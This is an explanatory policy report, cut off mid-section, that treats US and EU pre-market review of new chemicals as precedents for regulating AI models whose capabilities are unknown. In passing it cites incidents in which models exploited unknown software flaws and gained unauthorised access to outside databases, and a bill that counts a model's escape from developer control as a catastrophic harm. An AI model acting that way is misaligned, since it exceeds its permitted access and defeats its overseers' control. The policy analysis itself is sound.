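# Pre-market rules for new chemicals and organisms as precedents for regulating AI models with unknown capabilities

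## Background: rules that act before a product's hazards are known

A pre-market regime is a set of rules that applies to a product before anyone makes, sells or releases it. Medicines are the familiar example, but a new medicine reaches the regulator after years of trials. A new industrial chemical usually reaches the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with few or no test results, and the agency must still decide whether a factory may begin production. Officials and scientists also had to write rules before they knew much about the possible harms of recombinant DNA (genetic material that researchers join together from different organisms), field trials of engineered microbes and crops, and experiments that might make a virus more dangerous.

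Pre-market rules for new chemicals and organisms interest people who write about AI policy because developers of large AI models similarly train a model before finding out what it can do. Whether these rules make good precedents depends partly on how well they worked for chemicals and organisms, and partly on whether an AI model's abilities behave enough like toxicity or infectiousness for a rule to carry over.

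An agency that lacks data on a product's hazards can approve it, refuse it, require tests first, or allow it under restrictions until somebody has tested it. If the agency approves a chemical that turns out to cause cancer, people fall ill and the substance may stay in rivers for decades. If it requires a full set of animal studies for a chemical the firm expects to sell only in small quantities, the firm will probably drop the product, and nobody learns whether it was harmless. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a research group's report on California's AI law, calls the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public open to serious harm if they wait.

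### Hazard, exposure and risk

Household bleach irritates skin, can damage eyes, and gives off chlorine gas if someone mixes it with an acidic toilet cleaner. Toxicologists call the harm that something can do its hazard. Bleach has the same hazard in a bottle on a high shelf as in an open bucket on the bathroom floor, but the exposure differs. Exposure is the contact that people or the environment have with a substance. Risk is the likelihood and size of harm when hazard and exposure combine, so it is close to zero for the bottle on the shelf and fairly serious for a toddler next to the bucket.

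The distinction is useful to a regulator without data, because regulators can control exposure before anyone understands the hazard. Even if EPA does not know whether a new solvent damages the liver, it can require the manufacturer to keep the solvent in closed vessels, give workers respirators and release none of it into rivers. It can loosen those terms if later tests find no harm. But deciding how strict the restrictions should be still requires some estimate of the hazard, because precautions that suit a mild irritant will not suit a potent carcinogen.

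Three terms from AI also need definitions. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks and can be built into many products. A capability is a task, or a kind of task, that a model can perform under stated conditions, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program when it has a code editor and an hour of computing time. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a test because the elicitation was poor, so a failed test does not prove that the model lacks the capability.

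In the comparison with chemicals, capability corresponds to hazard, and access to the model corresponds to exposure. Access covers who can use the model, through which software, and in how many copies. The match is rough because one change can affect both. Giving a model a web browser, for example, brings it into contact with more of the world and also lets it do more.

### Four kinds of gate

Pre-market rules vary considerably in strength. The most important differences are who has to prove what and what happens if the regulator never responds.

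| Gate | What the company does before sale | Who must prove what | If the regulator says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the regulator or the public about the product | The regulator must find a reason to step in | Sale goes ahead |
| Notice with review | Sends a notice, then waits while the regulator examines it | The regulator must find grounds for concern, often with little data | Depends on the statute: the product passes, or the company keeps waiting |
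| Registration that requires data | Files a dossier with test results | The company must produce the data; the regulator must show danger before it restricts the product | Sale goes ahead once the dossier is complete |
| Approval | Submits evidence and waits for a decision | The company must persuade the regulator | No sale |

Many rules require only notice, which is often called registration. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, give the example of food facilities that serve US consumers, which must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and supply a name, address, contact details and the categories of food they handle. The FDA does not judge the food at that point, but it can use the registration to find the responsible party later. McKernon and colleagues observe that registration is often the first step towards legal action of any kind.

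The United States regulates new industrial chemicals through notice with review. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company must send EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The company must submit the data it already has but need not run a standard set of tests. Until 2016, it could begin production if EPA did not respond within the 90 days. Congress changed the law that year, and a company must now wait for EPA to reach a finding.

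Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, anyone who makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and, as McKernon and colleagues describe, supply its identity, its uses, and safety and toxicological information. One of the regulation's articles is titled "No data, no market". At registration, though, the agency checks only that the dossier is complete, not the quality of the studies, and the company may start making or importing the substance if it hears no objection within three weeks. Companies therefore pay for the evidence, but the authorities still have to make the case for a restriction. The exception is substances of very high concern, which companies need special authorisation to use.

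Under the 1938 US drug statute, an application for a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed its sale. In 1962 Congress abolished the automatic start, and manufacturers have needed FDA approval ever since. The episode is a good reason to judge any pre-market rule first by what happens when the regulator doesn't act. When a regulator is short of staff, the burden of delay falls on the public if products are allowed by default, and on the company if they are not.

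McKernon and colleagues use these older registries to argue for one covering AI. Developers would report a model's size, training data, computing time and evaluation results before public deployment, and pay fines if they did not. They would not need a licence. The proposal is closer to a notice requirement than to REACH in how much new evidence it demands from developers, who would mostly report information they already had.

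### The argument by analogy

The case for borrowing from chemicals and biology rests on three premises:

1. AI models have capabilities that nobody knows about when developers release them.
2. New chemicals and new organisms posed the same problem.
3. The devices that regulators used for chemicals and organisms would work for AI models.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably in AI models and escape detection, which they called the "unexpected capabilities problem." They therefore aimed their proposals at models that could have such capabilities, whether or not anyone had found them.

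The claim that capabilities are unknown at release has fairly broad support. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how statutes should define the most advanced models, treats these models as distinct partly because developers cannot readily predict their capabilities before building them and may not know them straight afterwards either. GovAI points to events since California passed its law in 2025, in which models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Those incidents prove that the capabilities are real, but they are weaker evidence that the capabilities were unexpected, because developers were already testing their models for hacking ability.

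Chemicals and AI models may not pose the same problem. When EPA does not know whether a new solvent causes cancer, it is usually because nobody has paid for the study, though toxicologists know which study to run. An AI model's danger may go unnoticed because nobody has thought of the task that would reveal it. Pathogen experiments seem closer to AI in this respect, which is one reason to examine several regulatory regimes and not only the one for chemicals.

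Even if everything so far is correct, these regulatory devices would transfer to AI models only if they worked in their first setting and the reason they worked still holds in the new one. A closed vessel protects workers from a solvent because the solvent cannot be copied to another factory. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download them, and a later order to contain the model achieves very little.

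### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training computation exceeds a set threshold, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact capabilities condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. The duty is only to notify, and it can fall due well before launch because developers can estimate their training computation in advance.

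Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report on enforcement of the Act, lists the safety duties that follow: providers must evaluate the model and run adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The requirement to evaluate resembles REACH because the company must produce evidence at its own expense. But unlike REACH, the Act itself does not require the company to submit a dossier before sale. Providers keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, on request.

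The Code of Practice is closer to registration that requires data. Published in July 2025, it is a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk write a Safety and Security Framework. They also write a report on each model before placing it on the market, and the AI Office normally receives this report by the launch date. They promise to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code therefore provides for a decision before release, but the developer makes it. Under Commitment 8, signatories must also state who in the company holds each of four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code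 of Practice* (2026).

The powers to enforce these duties, including through fines, took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, even before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch, and the Office may run its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Providers still do not need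 permission to release a model, and it stays on sale unless the Commission intervenes.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, left these duties intact but postponed the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as recruitment software and safety components in machines, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It also added prohibitions, including one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A ban like this differs from a gate because lawmakers knew about the harm before they wrote the rule.

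### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, its central duties require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A developer must also publish a report about each new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model. The Act requires notice, mostly to the public, and does not make launch conditional on the state's review of the report. Under the bargain GovAI describes, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims.

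New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for requiring notice rather than a fixed list of tests that will soon be out of date. The argument is weaker for unknown capabilities, because a developer can disclose only what it has looked for and found.

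Under Illinois's SB 315, Tam reports, developers will face annual independent audits of their compliance from 2028. An auditor can establish whether a company kept its promises, which California's law does not guarantee. But the audits are not tied to releases, so a company may launch several models between them. The Illinois law therefore still belongs under notice, with an outside check on whether the notice was honest. Connecticut's narrower statute covers whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risk, and does not require a model to pass any check before release.

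### The federal order and the White House accord

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 created a voluntary process that resembles notice with review. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a developer may submit a model so that officials can measure its hacking ability against a classified benchmark. If officials designate it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, the same time EPA has to review a new chemical.

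The resemblance to chemical review ends after those 30 days. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the government gained no power to approve or block a launch. The developer may release the model whether officials object or stay silent. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how thorough the review is, because the administration completed the detailed framework around the start of August but did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

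The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker. It fits none of the four gates, because a signatory can release a model without sending anything to the government or waiting for anyone. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control. Companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length, including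 its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Proposals from the autumn of 2026

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. The bill would override only state laws that are less strict, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Other members of Congress have published an outline of a separate SAFE AI Act. Neither proposal had become law by the beginning of December.

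California's plans are more detailed. In November a state agency published recommendations under which developers would have to meet baseline standards throughout a model's development. Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could also order a model to halt if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat, and the order would bind the developer before any court had reviewed it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state might also assign evaluators to companies instead of letting them hire their own, and might cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The developer would have to produce evidence,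 as under REACH, but the state would have to prove the danger before it could stop a model. All of this needs legislation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work on it with the legislature from January.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that places a heavier burden on the government (summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. The Department of Commerce could block a release only by showing a federal judge in Washington a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50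 people. The department might meet that standard if it already had strong test results, but it would struggle to do so for a capability that no evaluator had yet found.

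## US review of new chemicals before manufacture

Suppose a company in Ohio has invented solvent K, which removes grease from metal parts. Its chemists have made a few litres in the laboratory, and TSCA did not require them to tell EPA because they made no more than their research needed. The company now wants to make 60 tonnes a year and sell the solvent to car-parts factories. Solvent K counts as a new chemical because it is not on the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of chemicals in US commerce. The company must therefore send EPA a premanufacture notice and wait for an answer before it starts production.

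### What the company has to hand over

The current federal regulation, eCFR's *Premanufacture Notification* (1983), sets out what a PMN must contain. The company gives solvent K's molecular structure, its likely impurities and by-products, and the maximum amount the company expects to make in the first year and in any 12 months of the first three years. It describes each intended use and estimates its share of production. It supplies a diagram of the process at its own factory and marks where solvent could escape. It also estimates how many workers will be exposed to the solvent and for how long, and lists the gloves or respirators they will wear. EPA can use these details to estimate exposure even if nobody has studied the solvent's hazards.

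The company must also submit every test result it holds on solvent K's effects on health or the environment, whatever the age, quality or outcome of the study. If its staff know of a relevant study held by someone else, the company must describe it. If a test is still running when the company submits the notice, it must state the test's purpose and expected completion date, and pass on any results that arrive during the review.

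A company that has never exposed a rat to solvent K can say so in its notice, and the notice is still complete unless a separate EPA testing rule already covers the chemical. Suppose the company has tested whether the solvent irritates skin and whether it damages bacterial DNA, but has not studied what happens to an animal that breathes the vapour for months.

*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, gave EPA's estimate that most companies' notices for new chemicals contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and some took over a year, so companies had little reason to run them voluntarily. The figures are more than twenty years old and come from before Congress strengthened the law, but they show how companies behaved when the law required them to share the evidence they had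 but not to produce any. The duty to share may have discouraged testing, since a company that ran a study had to report a bad result.

### From the notice to the first batch

EPA first spends two or three days checking that the notice is complete, and the 90-day review period does not start until it is. The agency can extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause, such as waiting for further information. The company can also ask to suspend the review period, which it may prefer to an unfavourable decision.

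During the review, EPA staff search the scientific literature and the agency's own files, look for tested chemicals with a similar structure, and estimate how much of the new chemical will reach rivers and how much workers will breathe in. If EPA finds that a close relative of solvent K damaged the kidneys of rats, it can compare the dose that harmed them with the amount of vapour a worker would inhale beside a degreasing tank. According to GAO, in the early 2000s EPA cleared most chemicals after a first screening and gave only about 20% a full review.

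At the end, EPA must make one of five findings.

| EPA's finding | What EPA must do next |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Ban or limit it by order, or propose a rule that does so |
| EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation | Issue a section 5(e) order |
| Without enough information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Issue a section 5(e) order |
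| Companies will make a lot of it, and a lot may reach people or the environment | Issue a section 5(e) order |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish the finding; the company may start at once |

Yen and Bowers (2021) point out in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that Congress never defined "unreasonable risk". Since 2016, EPA has had to judge that risk without considering what a restriction would cost.

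Solvent K would probably receive the third finding, because its relative harmed rats and nobody has tested whether solvent K does too. EPA would then issue a section 5(e) order, which might require the company to keep the solvent in closed tanks, give workers respirators, and stop after producing a set amount unless it has delivered a 90-day inhalation study in rats. Companies usually negotiate the terms and sign the order, which is then called a consent order. EPA can later loosen or cancel the restrictions if the rats stay healthy, or tighten them if the results are worse than expected.

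The company can now begin manufacture. Within 30 days of making the first batch, it sends EPA a notice of commencement, and EPA adds solvent K to the Inventory. GAO reported that EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 submissions for new chemicals by 2005, and that companies had gone on to manufacture only about 20,000 of those chemicals.

Once solvent K is on the Inventory, it is no longer new, so a competitor can make it without sending a PMN. The forecasts in the notice do not bind the company that submitted it. The order restricts only the company that received it, so EPA relies on the significant new use rule to cover everyone else.

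### What Congress changed in 2016

Under the original law, a company could manufacture a new chemical if EPA took no action. The agency could issue a section 5(e) order only if it lacked the information for a reasoned evaluation and also made one of two findings. It had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make it in substantial quantities and that people or the environment might be substantially exposed.

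For a chemical with modest production, this meant that EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests for danger. In solvent K's case, the damaged rat kidneys might have been enough. But if solvent K had not resembled any tested chemical, EPA would have known even less about it and had a weaker case for restricting it.

The 2016 amendments, known as the Lautenberg Act, replaced the "and" between the two conditions with an "or", so a lack of information is now enough for an order, even without any sign of harm. EPA must also issue the order once it makes one of the relevant findings. If EPA misses its review deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company can no longer start manufacturing until EPA decides.

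Companies still do not have to prove their chemicals safe, because EPA makes that finding. But when EPA lacks information or is slow, a company's chemical now stays off the market or comes with restrictions, so the company bears the consequences that used to fall on the public.

Congress was much more lenient with chemicals that were already in use. About 62,000 were in commerce when EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, and the 1976 law let companies keep making them without review. To order tests on one of them, EPA had to show possible risk or substantial exposure and then write a regulation. GAO found that by 2005 EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200. Restrictions were just as hard to impose. Yen and Bowers describe how a federal appeals court struck down parts of EPA's asbestos rule in 1991 because the agency had to weigh the costs of its actions when deciding whether a risk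 was unreasonable.

The 2016 amendments require EPA to select and evaluate older chemicals, but the work is slow. In June 2026 the agency was under a court order to finish ten evaluations by the end of the year, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). A car-parts factory choosing a solvent may therefore have to decide between solvent K, which requires respirators and record-keeping, and an older product that EPA has never examined.

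### Restrictions, delays and money

EPA now restricts most of the new chemicals whose review it completes. Beveridge & Diamond report that in the first half of 2026 EPA found only 13 substances "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", 11 of them chemicals and two engineered microorganisms. In every other completed review, EPA found that the substance may present an unreasonable risk, which required it to issue an order restricting the substance.

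The pattern goes back to the amendments. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, Engler (2026) gave a Senate committee a table of EPA's decisions by year. The share that included restrictions rose from 22% in 2016 to 88% in 2017, and it has stayed above 80% in every full year since except 2021. Engler spent 17 years at EPA, where he helped review thousands of chemicals, and now speaks for a coalition of chemical companies.

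Engler argues that missing data cannot explain these numbers. He says EPA restricts any chemical with more than a low hazard, however many studies the company submits. One client had developed a biodegradable laundry ingredient that could harm aquatic life at high enough concentrations. Engler says a processing site could exceed EPA's level of concern only by using seven times the annual production, which was more than the whole US laundry detergent market would need. EPA restricted the ingredient anyway because it could not rule out that someone might one day exceed that level.

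Engler's examples come from his own clients, and EPA might describe these cases differently. But if he is right, section 5(e) orders have a serious flaw. The restrictions are supposed to give companies a reason to test their chemicals, since testing can get the restrictions lifted. According to Engler, companies have learned that tests neither shorten the review nor lift the restrictions unless they show that the hazard is low, so they don't pay for tests. Customers also avoid restricted chemicals, because a missing safety record can bring fines of nearly $50,000 a day.

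There is a reasonable case for some of the restrictions he dislikes. A test that confirms a hazard removes EPA's uncertainty about the chemical, but workers may still need the respirators. Environmental groups have questioned whether the programme does enough to ensure that new chemicals are safe, according to the National Law Review's introduction to a 2026 panel discussion on the reviews.

The delays are harder to defend. EPA had 571 section 5 submissions pending on 1 June 2026, including premanufacture notices and exemption applications, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. That was down slightly from 584 in January. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a web page from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, lists 453 cases as of 28 May. Of these, 416 (92%) had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 (68%) had been pending for more than a year. The council's total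 is lower than the law firm's, probably because it leaves out some types of submission. The council wants Congress to change the law, but nobody seriously disputes that EPA misses most of its deadlines.

Companies are also sending fewer notices. Engler reports that EPA received at least 600 PMNs a year before the amendments, 437 in fiscal year 2017 and 156 in fiscal year 2025. Notices of commencement fell from 364 in 2015 to 42 in 2025. He blames the restrictions and the waiting. Higher fees may also have contributed, since the standard fee for a PMN rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in 2018 and to $37,000 in 2024. Neither explanation shows whether the abandoned chemicals were safer or more dangerous than those already on sale.

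More staff might shorten the queue, though the evidence is mixed. Engler says that the number of decisions did not change substantially after Congress raised the programme's budget in fiscal year 2023, but his own table shows a rise from 96 decisions in 2022 to 101 in 2023 and 144 in 2024, then a fall to 89 in 2025. EPA's total workforce is also about 20% smaller than under the Biden administration, according to National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026). National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that the agency has moved some of its research scientists into the chemicals office to help with late assessments. Engler attributes other delays to poor applications and to EPA's own errors, which extra reviewers would only partly fix. In December 2024 EPA tightened its rules on what a notice must contain,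 partly to reduce such delays, and those rules now face a challenge in a federal appeals court.

Even the funding for existing reviewers is uncertain. EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it only to 11 December and put off any wider changes to the law until after the elections (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). A longer renewal was still on the outgoing Congress's agenda in mid-November, according to the National Law Review.

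### Complaints from EPA's own scientists

Engler thinks EPA's reviews are too cautious, but in 2021 four EPA scientists who assessed new chemicals alleged that managers had pressed them to delete or play down evidence of harms such as cancer and miscarriage. They also alleged that managers had sometimes changed the assessments themselves. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that represents government whistleblowers, helped the scientists make their complaint.

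In findings published in September 2024, EPA's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct inside the agency, concluded that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists for raising their concerns. The retaliation included poorer performance ratings and reassignment to other work. The Inspector General did not determine in these findings how many chemicals had gone on sale with restrictions that were too weak.

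Both complaints can be correct. EPA may restrict nine out of ten chemicals and still restrict some of them too lightly, because it bases the terms of each order on an estimate of the hazard. If a manager removes the rat kidney findings from solvent K's assessment, EPA might still issue the company an order that requires gloves but not respirators. The share of chemicals under restriction is therefore a poor measure of how well EPA protects workers.

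A law like this one also invites pressure on EPA. No company can start until EPA makes its finding, so a late decision loses the company money, and the quickest way to finish the case is often to decide that a doubtful hazard does not matter. Under the 1976 law, a company had less reason to press for a decision because it could wait out the 90 days and then start.

### The European alternative

Under REACH, the company would have to pay for more of the evidence before it sold solvent K. The required studies increase with the amount a company makes or imports each year. From one tonne, they include tests of properties such as skin irritation, damage to bacterial genes, short-term toxicity and harm to water fleas. From ten tonnes, they normally also include a 28-day study of repeated doses in animals and a first screen for effects on reproduction. At 60 tonnes, solvent K would need both sets.

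The rule is still weaker than its slogan, "no data, no market". A company can fill some gaps with results from similar chemicals instead of new tests. The longer animal studies become standard only from 100 tonnes, and a company may submit a plan for those studies and sell the chemical before the results arrive. EU law now requires the European Chemicals Agency to check the quality of at least 20% of registrations, which leaves most of them without a thorough check.

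REACH has two advantages over the American system. It covers chemicals that were already on the market, which companies had to register in stages up to 2018, and it tells a company in advance which studies it will need. But a fixed list of studies can require unnecessary tests for a particular chemical and omit the one that would reveal its danger. For solvent K, EPA could ask for a 90-day inhalation study at 60 tonnes because of what it knew about a similar molecule, while the standard European list would require only a 28-day study.

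An unpredictable wait may deter companies more than tests they can plan for. Engler told the Senate, without giving a number, that some companies now give up on the US market and launch their chemicals elsewhere, "even in the European Union under REACH".

### Conditions for untested AI models

A regulator of AI models could borrow the section 5(e) order fairly directly. Suppose nobody has tested whether a new model can break into a well-defended company network. Until an evaluator had run that test, the regulator could let the developer sell the model only to a limited group of identified customers, with hacking requests blocked and use monitored. The regulator would not have to prove that the model can break in. The closest current proposal, Anthropic's draft federal bill, is much weaker because the government would have to prove the danger in court. That would put officials in roughly the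 same position as EPA under the 1976 law when a new chemical resembled nothing in its files.

The duty to hand over existing data would also transfer well to AI, and it would be a small burden because developers already run many tests for their own purposes. A rule modelled on the PMN would require them to give the regulator every relevant result, including results from unfinished tests and tests they considered badly designed, and not just a summary in a published report. The regulator should also be able to order further tests, because otherwise the rule would reward developers who avoided testing.

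It is harder to decide when the conditions should end. Toxicologists broadly agree on how to run a 90-day inhalation study, so solvent K's manufacturer knows what it has to deliver. AI evaluators have no agreed tests for most capabilities, and a model that fails a hacking test may pass it a month later with better elicitation. A general-purpose model can also do so many things that a regulator could always say it lacked sufficient information. To avoid restricting every model indefinitely, the regulator would have to name the capability that worries it, the test, and the result that would lift the restriction. This would miss dangers nobody had thought of, but it would give developers a reason to test for the dangers the regulator had named.

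Pre-market review takes staff, and EPA has fallen far behind with a few hundred notices a year, even though most of its new chemicals belong to families that its toxicologists have seen before. An AI regulator would have fewer products to review if it dealt only with the largest models, but it would compete with the companies it regulated for a small pool of specialists. If it could not hire enough, developers would wait, as chemical companies do now, and press for faster decisions. The regulator would therefore need a steady budget and protection for reviewers who reported dangers that their managers did not want to hear about.

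## Predicting hazard from similar chemicals, and capability from similar models

EPA suspected that solvent K might harm the kidneys because a similar chemical had harmed them in rats. Toxicologists call the similar chemical an analogue when they use its data in place of new tests. The reasoning depends on a structure-activity relationship (SAR), a rule for predicting a chemical's behavior from its molecular structure. AI developers reason in much the same way when they test small models to forecast what a larger one can do.

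### How EPA predicts without tests

EPA's simplest method is to classify a chemical by family. Reviewers have learned from earlier notices that some families tend to cause particular harms, and, according to GAO, they flag new members of those families for possible testing or controls. This method requires no calculation, but it cannot distinguish a mild member of a family from a potent one.

An analogue gives a more specific prediction, but somebody has to choose it. EPA's ECOSAR program estimates toxicity to fish, water fleas and algae, and its manual (EPA, 2022) uses the insecticide permethrin as an example of a difficult choice. Permethrin contains an ester group, a vinyl halide group and the larger structure typical of pyrethroids, so ECOSAR places it in three classes and gives a prediction for each. The data for esters fit their prediction line best, with a correlation of −0.88, against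 −0.74 for pyrethroids and −0.30 for vinyl halides. EPA still favours the pyrethroid estimate, because that class matches much more of the molecule and is far more toxic to fish than ordinary esters. A reviewer who chose the ester class for its better fit would have underestimated the danger. When the choice is unclear, reviewers traditionally use the estimate that predicts the highest toxicity until someone runs a test.

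A small change to a molecule can also make an analogue useless. Carbamate insecticides work by binding an enzyme that nerves need. EPA's *Procedure for using ECOSAR as a Line of Evidence* (2022) therefore warns reviewers not to treat a breakdown product that has lost the carbamate group as being as toxic as the original insecticide.

### A worked example

ECOSAR relies mainly on the octanol-water partition coefficient, or Kow. To measure it, a chemist shakes a chemical with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, lets the two liquids separate, and divides the chemical's concentration in the octanol by its concentration in the water. Chemists use the logarithm because the values vary so widely. A log Kow of 3 means the concentration is 1,000 times higher in the octanol. Octanol behaves roughly like the fatty membranes around living cells, so a chemical with a high log Kow tends to leave the water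 and build up in fish.

For each class of chemicals, EPA plots log Kow against measured toxicity and fits a straight line. Wright, Fay and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology Document for the ECOlogical Structure-Activity Relationship Model (ECOSAR) Class Program*, give this line for chemicals with a single epoxide group:

log LC50 = 0.0922 − 0.5459 × log Kow

The LC50, measured here in millimoles per litre, is the concentration of a chemical that kills half the fish in 96 hours. A lower LC50 means the chemical is more toxic.

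Phenyl glycidyl ether, an ingredient in some epoxy resins, has a log Kow of 1.6 and a molecular weight of 150. If nobody had tested it, a reviewer could estimate its toxicity as follows:

1. Multiply 0.5459 by 1.6, which gives 0.873.
2. Subtract that from 0.0922, which gives −0.781.
3. Raise 10 to the power of −0.781, which gives 0.166 millimoles per litre.
4. Multiply by the molecular weight, which gives about 25 milligrams per litre.

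The measured LC50 is 43 milligrams per litre, so the estimate makes the chemical look 1.7 times as toxic as it is. EPA rates any LC50 from 1 to 100 milligrams per litre as a moderate concern, so the error would not have changed the rating. This is a lenient check, though, because phenyl glycidyl ether was one of the seven chemicals EPA used to fit the line.

### Outside the applicability domain

A model's applicability domain is the range of cases in which somebody has shown that it works. For four-day fish tests, ECOSAR's usual upper limit is a log Kow of 5. Chemicals above that limit dissolve so poorly that EPA generally expects them not to affect fish in a test that short, even in water saturated with them.

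The insecticide endrin also contains an epoxide group, but its log Kow of 5.5 is above the limit. A reviewer who used the line anyway would predict an LC50 of about 0.47 milligrams per litre. The measured value in EPA's table is 0.00041, so endrin is more than 1,100 times as toxic as the line predicts. Applying the limit would give an even worse prediction, that endrin has no effect at all. Endrin kills by disrupting nerve signals, which the epoxide line does not account for. EPA labelled endrin "excess toxic" and left it out when fitting the line. Endrin is a pesticide, so it would not go through the new chemicals programme, but a new industrial chemical could also be toxic through a mechanism that the rest of its class does not share.

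Some of ECOSAR's lines rest on far less evidence than others. The line for fish and neutral organics, a broad group that includes alcohols and ethers, uses results for 296 chemicals. For the effect of phenol amines on algae, EPA had a measurement for only one chemical. It drew a line from that result to a point borrowed from the neutral organics, on the theory that most classes behave alike once log Kow is high enough.

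EPA has no formula for deciding when a chemical is outside the domain. According to Wright and colleagues, experts have not agreed on one, so staff and managers judge the uncertainty case by case. ECOSAR accepts molecules with a molecular weight above its recommended limit of 1,000, so users have to notice the problem themselves. EPA (2015) also warns that the program does not account for nanomaterials, which may be toxic in entirely new ways. EPA's use of analogues later faced a harder test with GenX, a substitute for an older PFAS.

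### EPA's predictions against European tests

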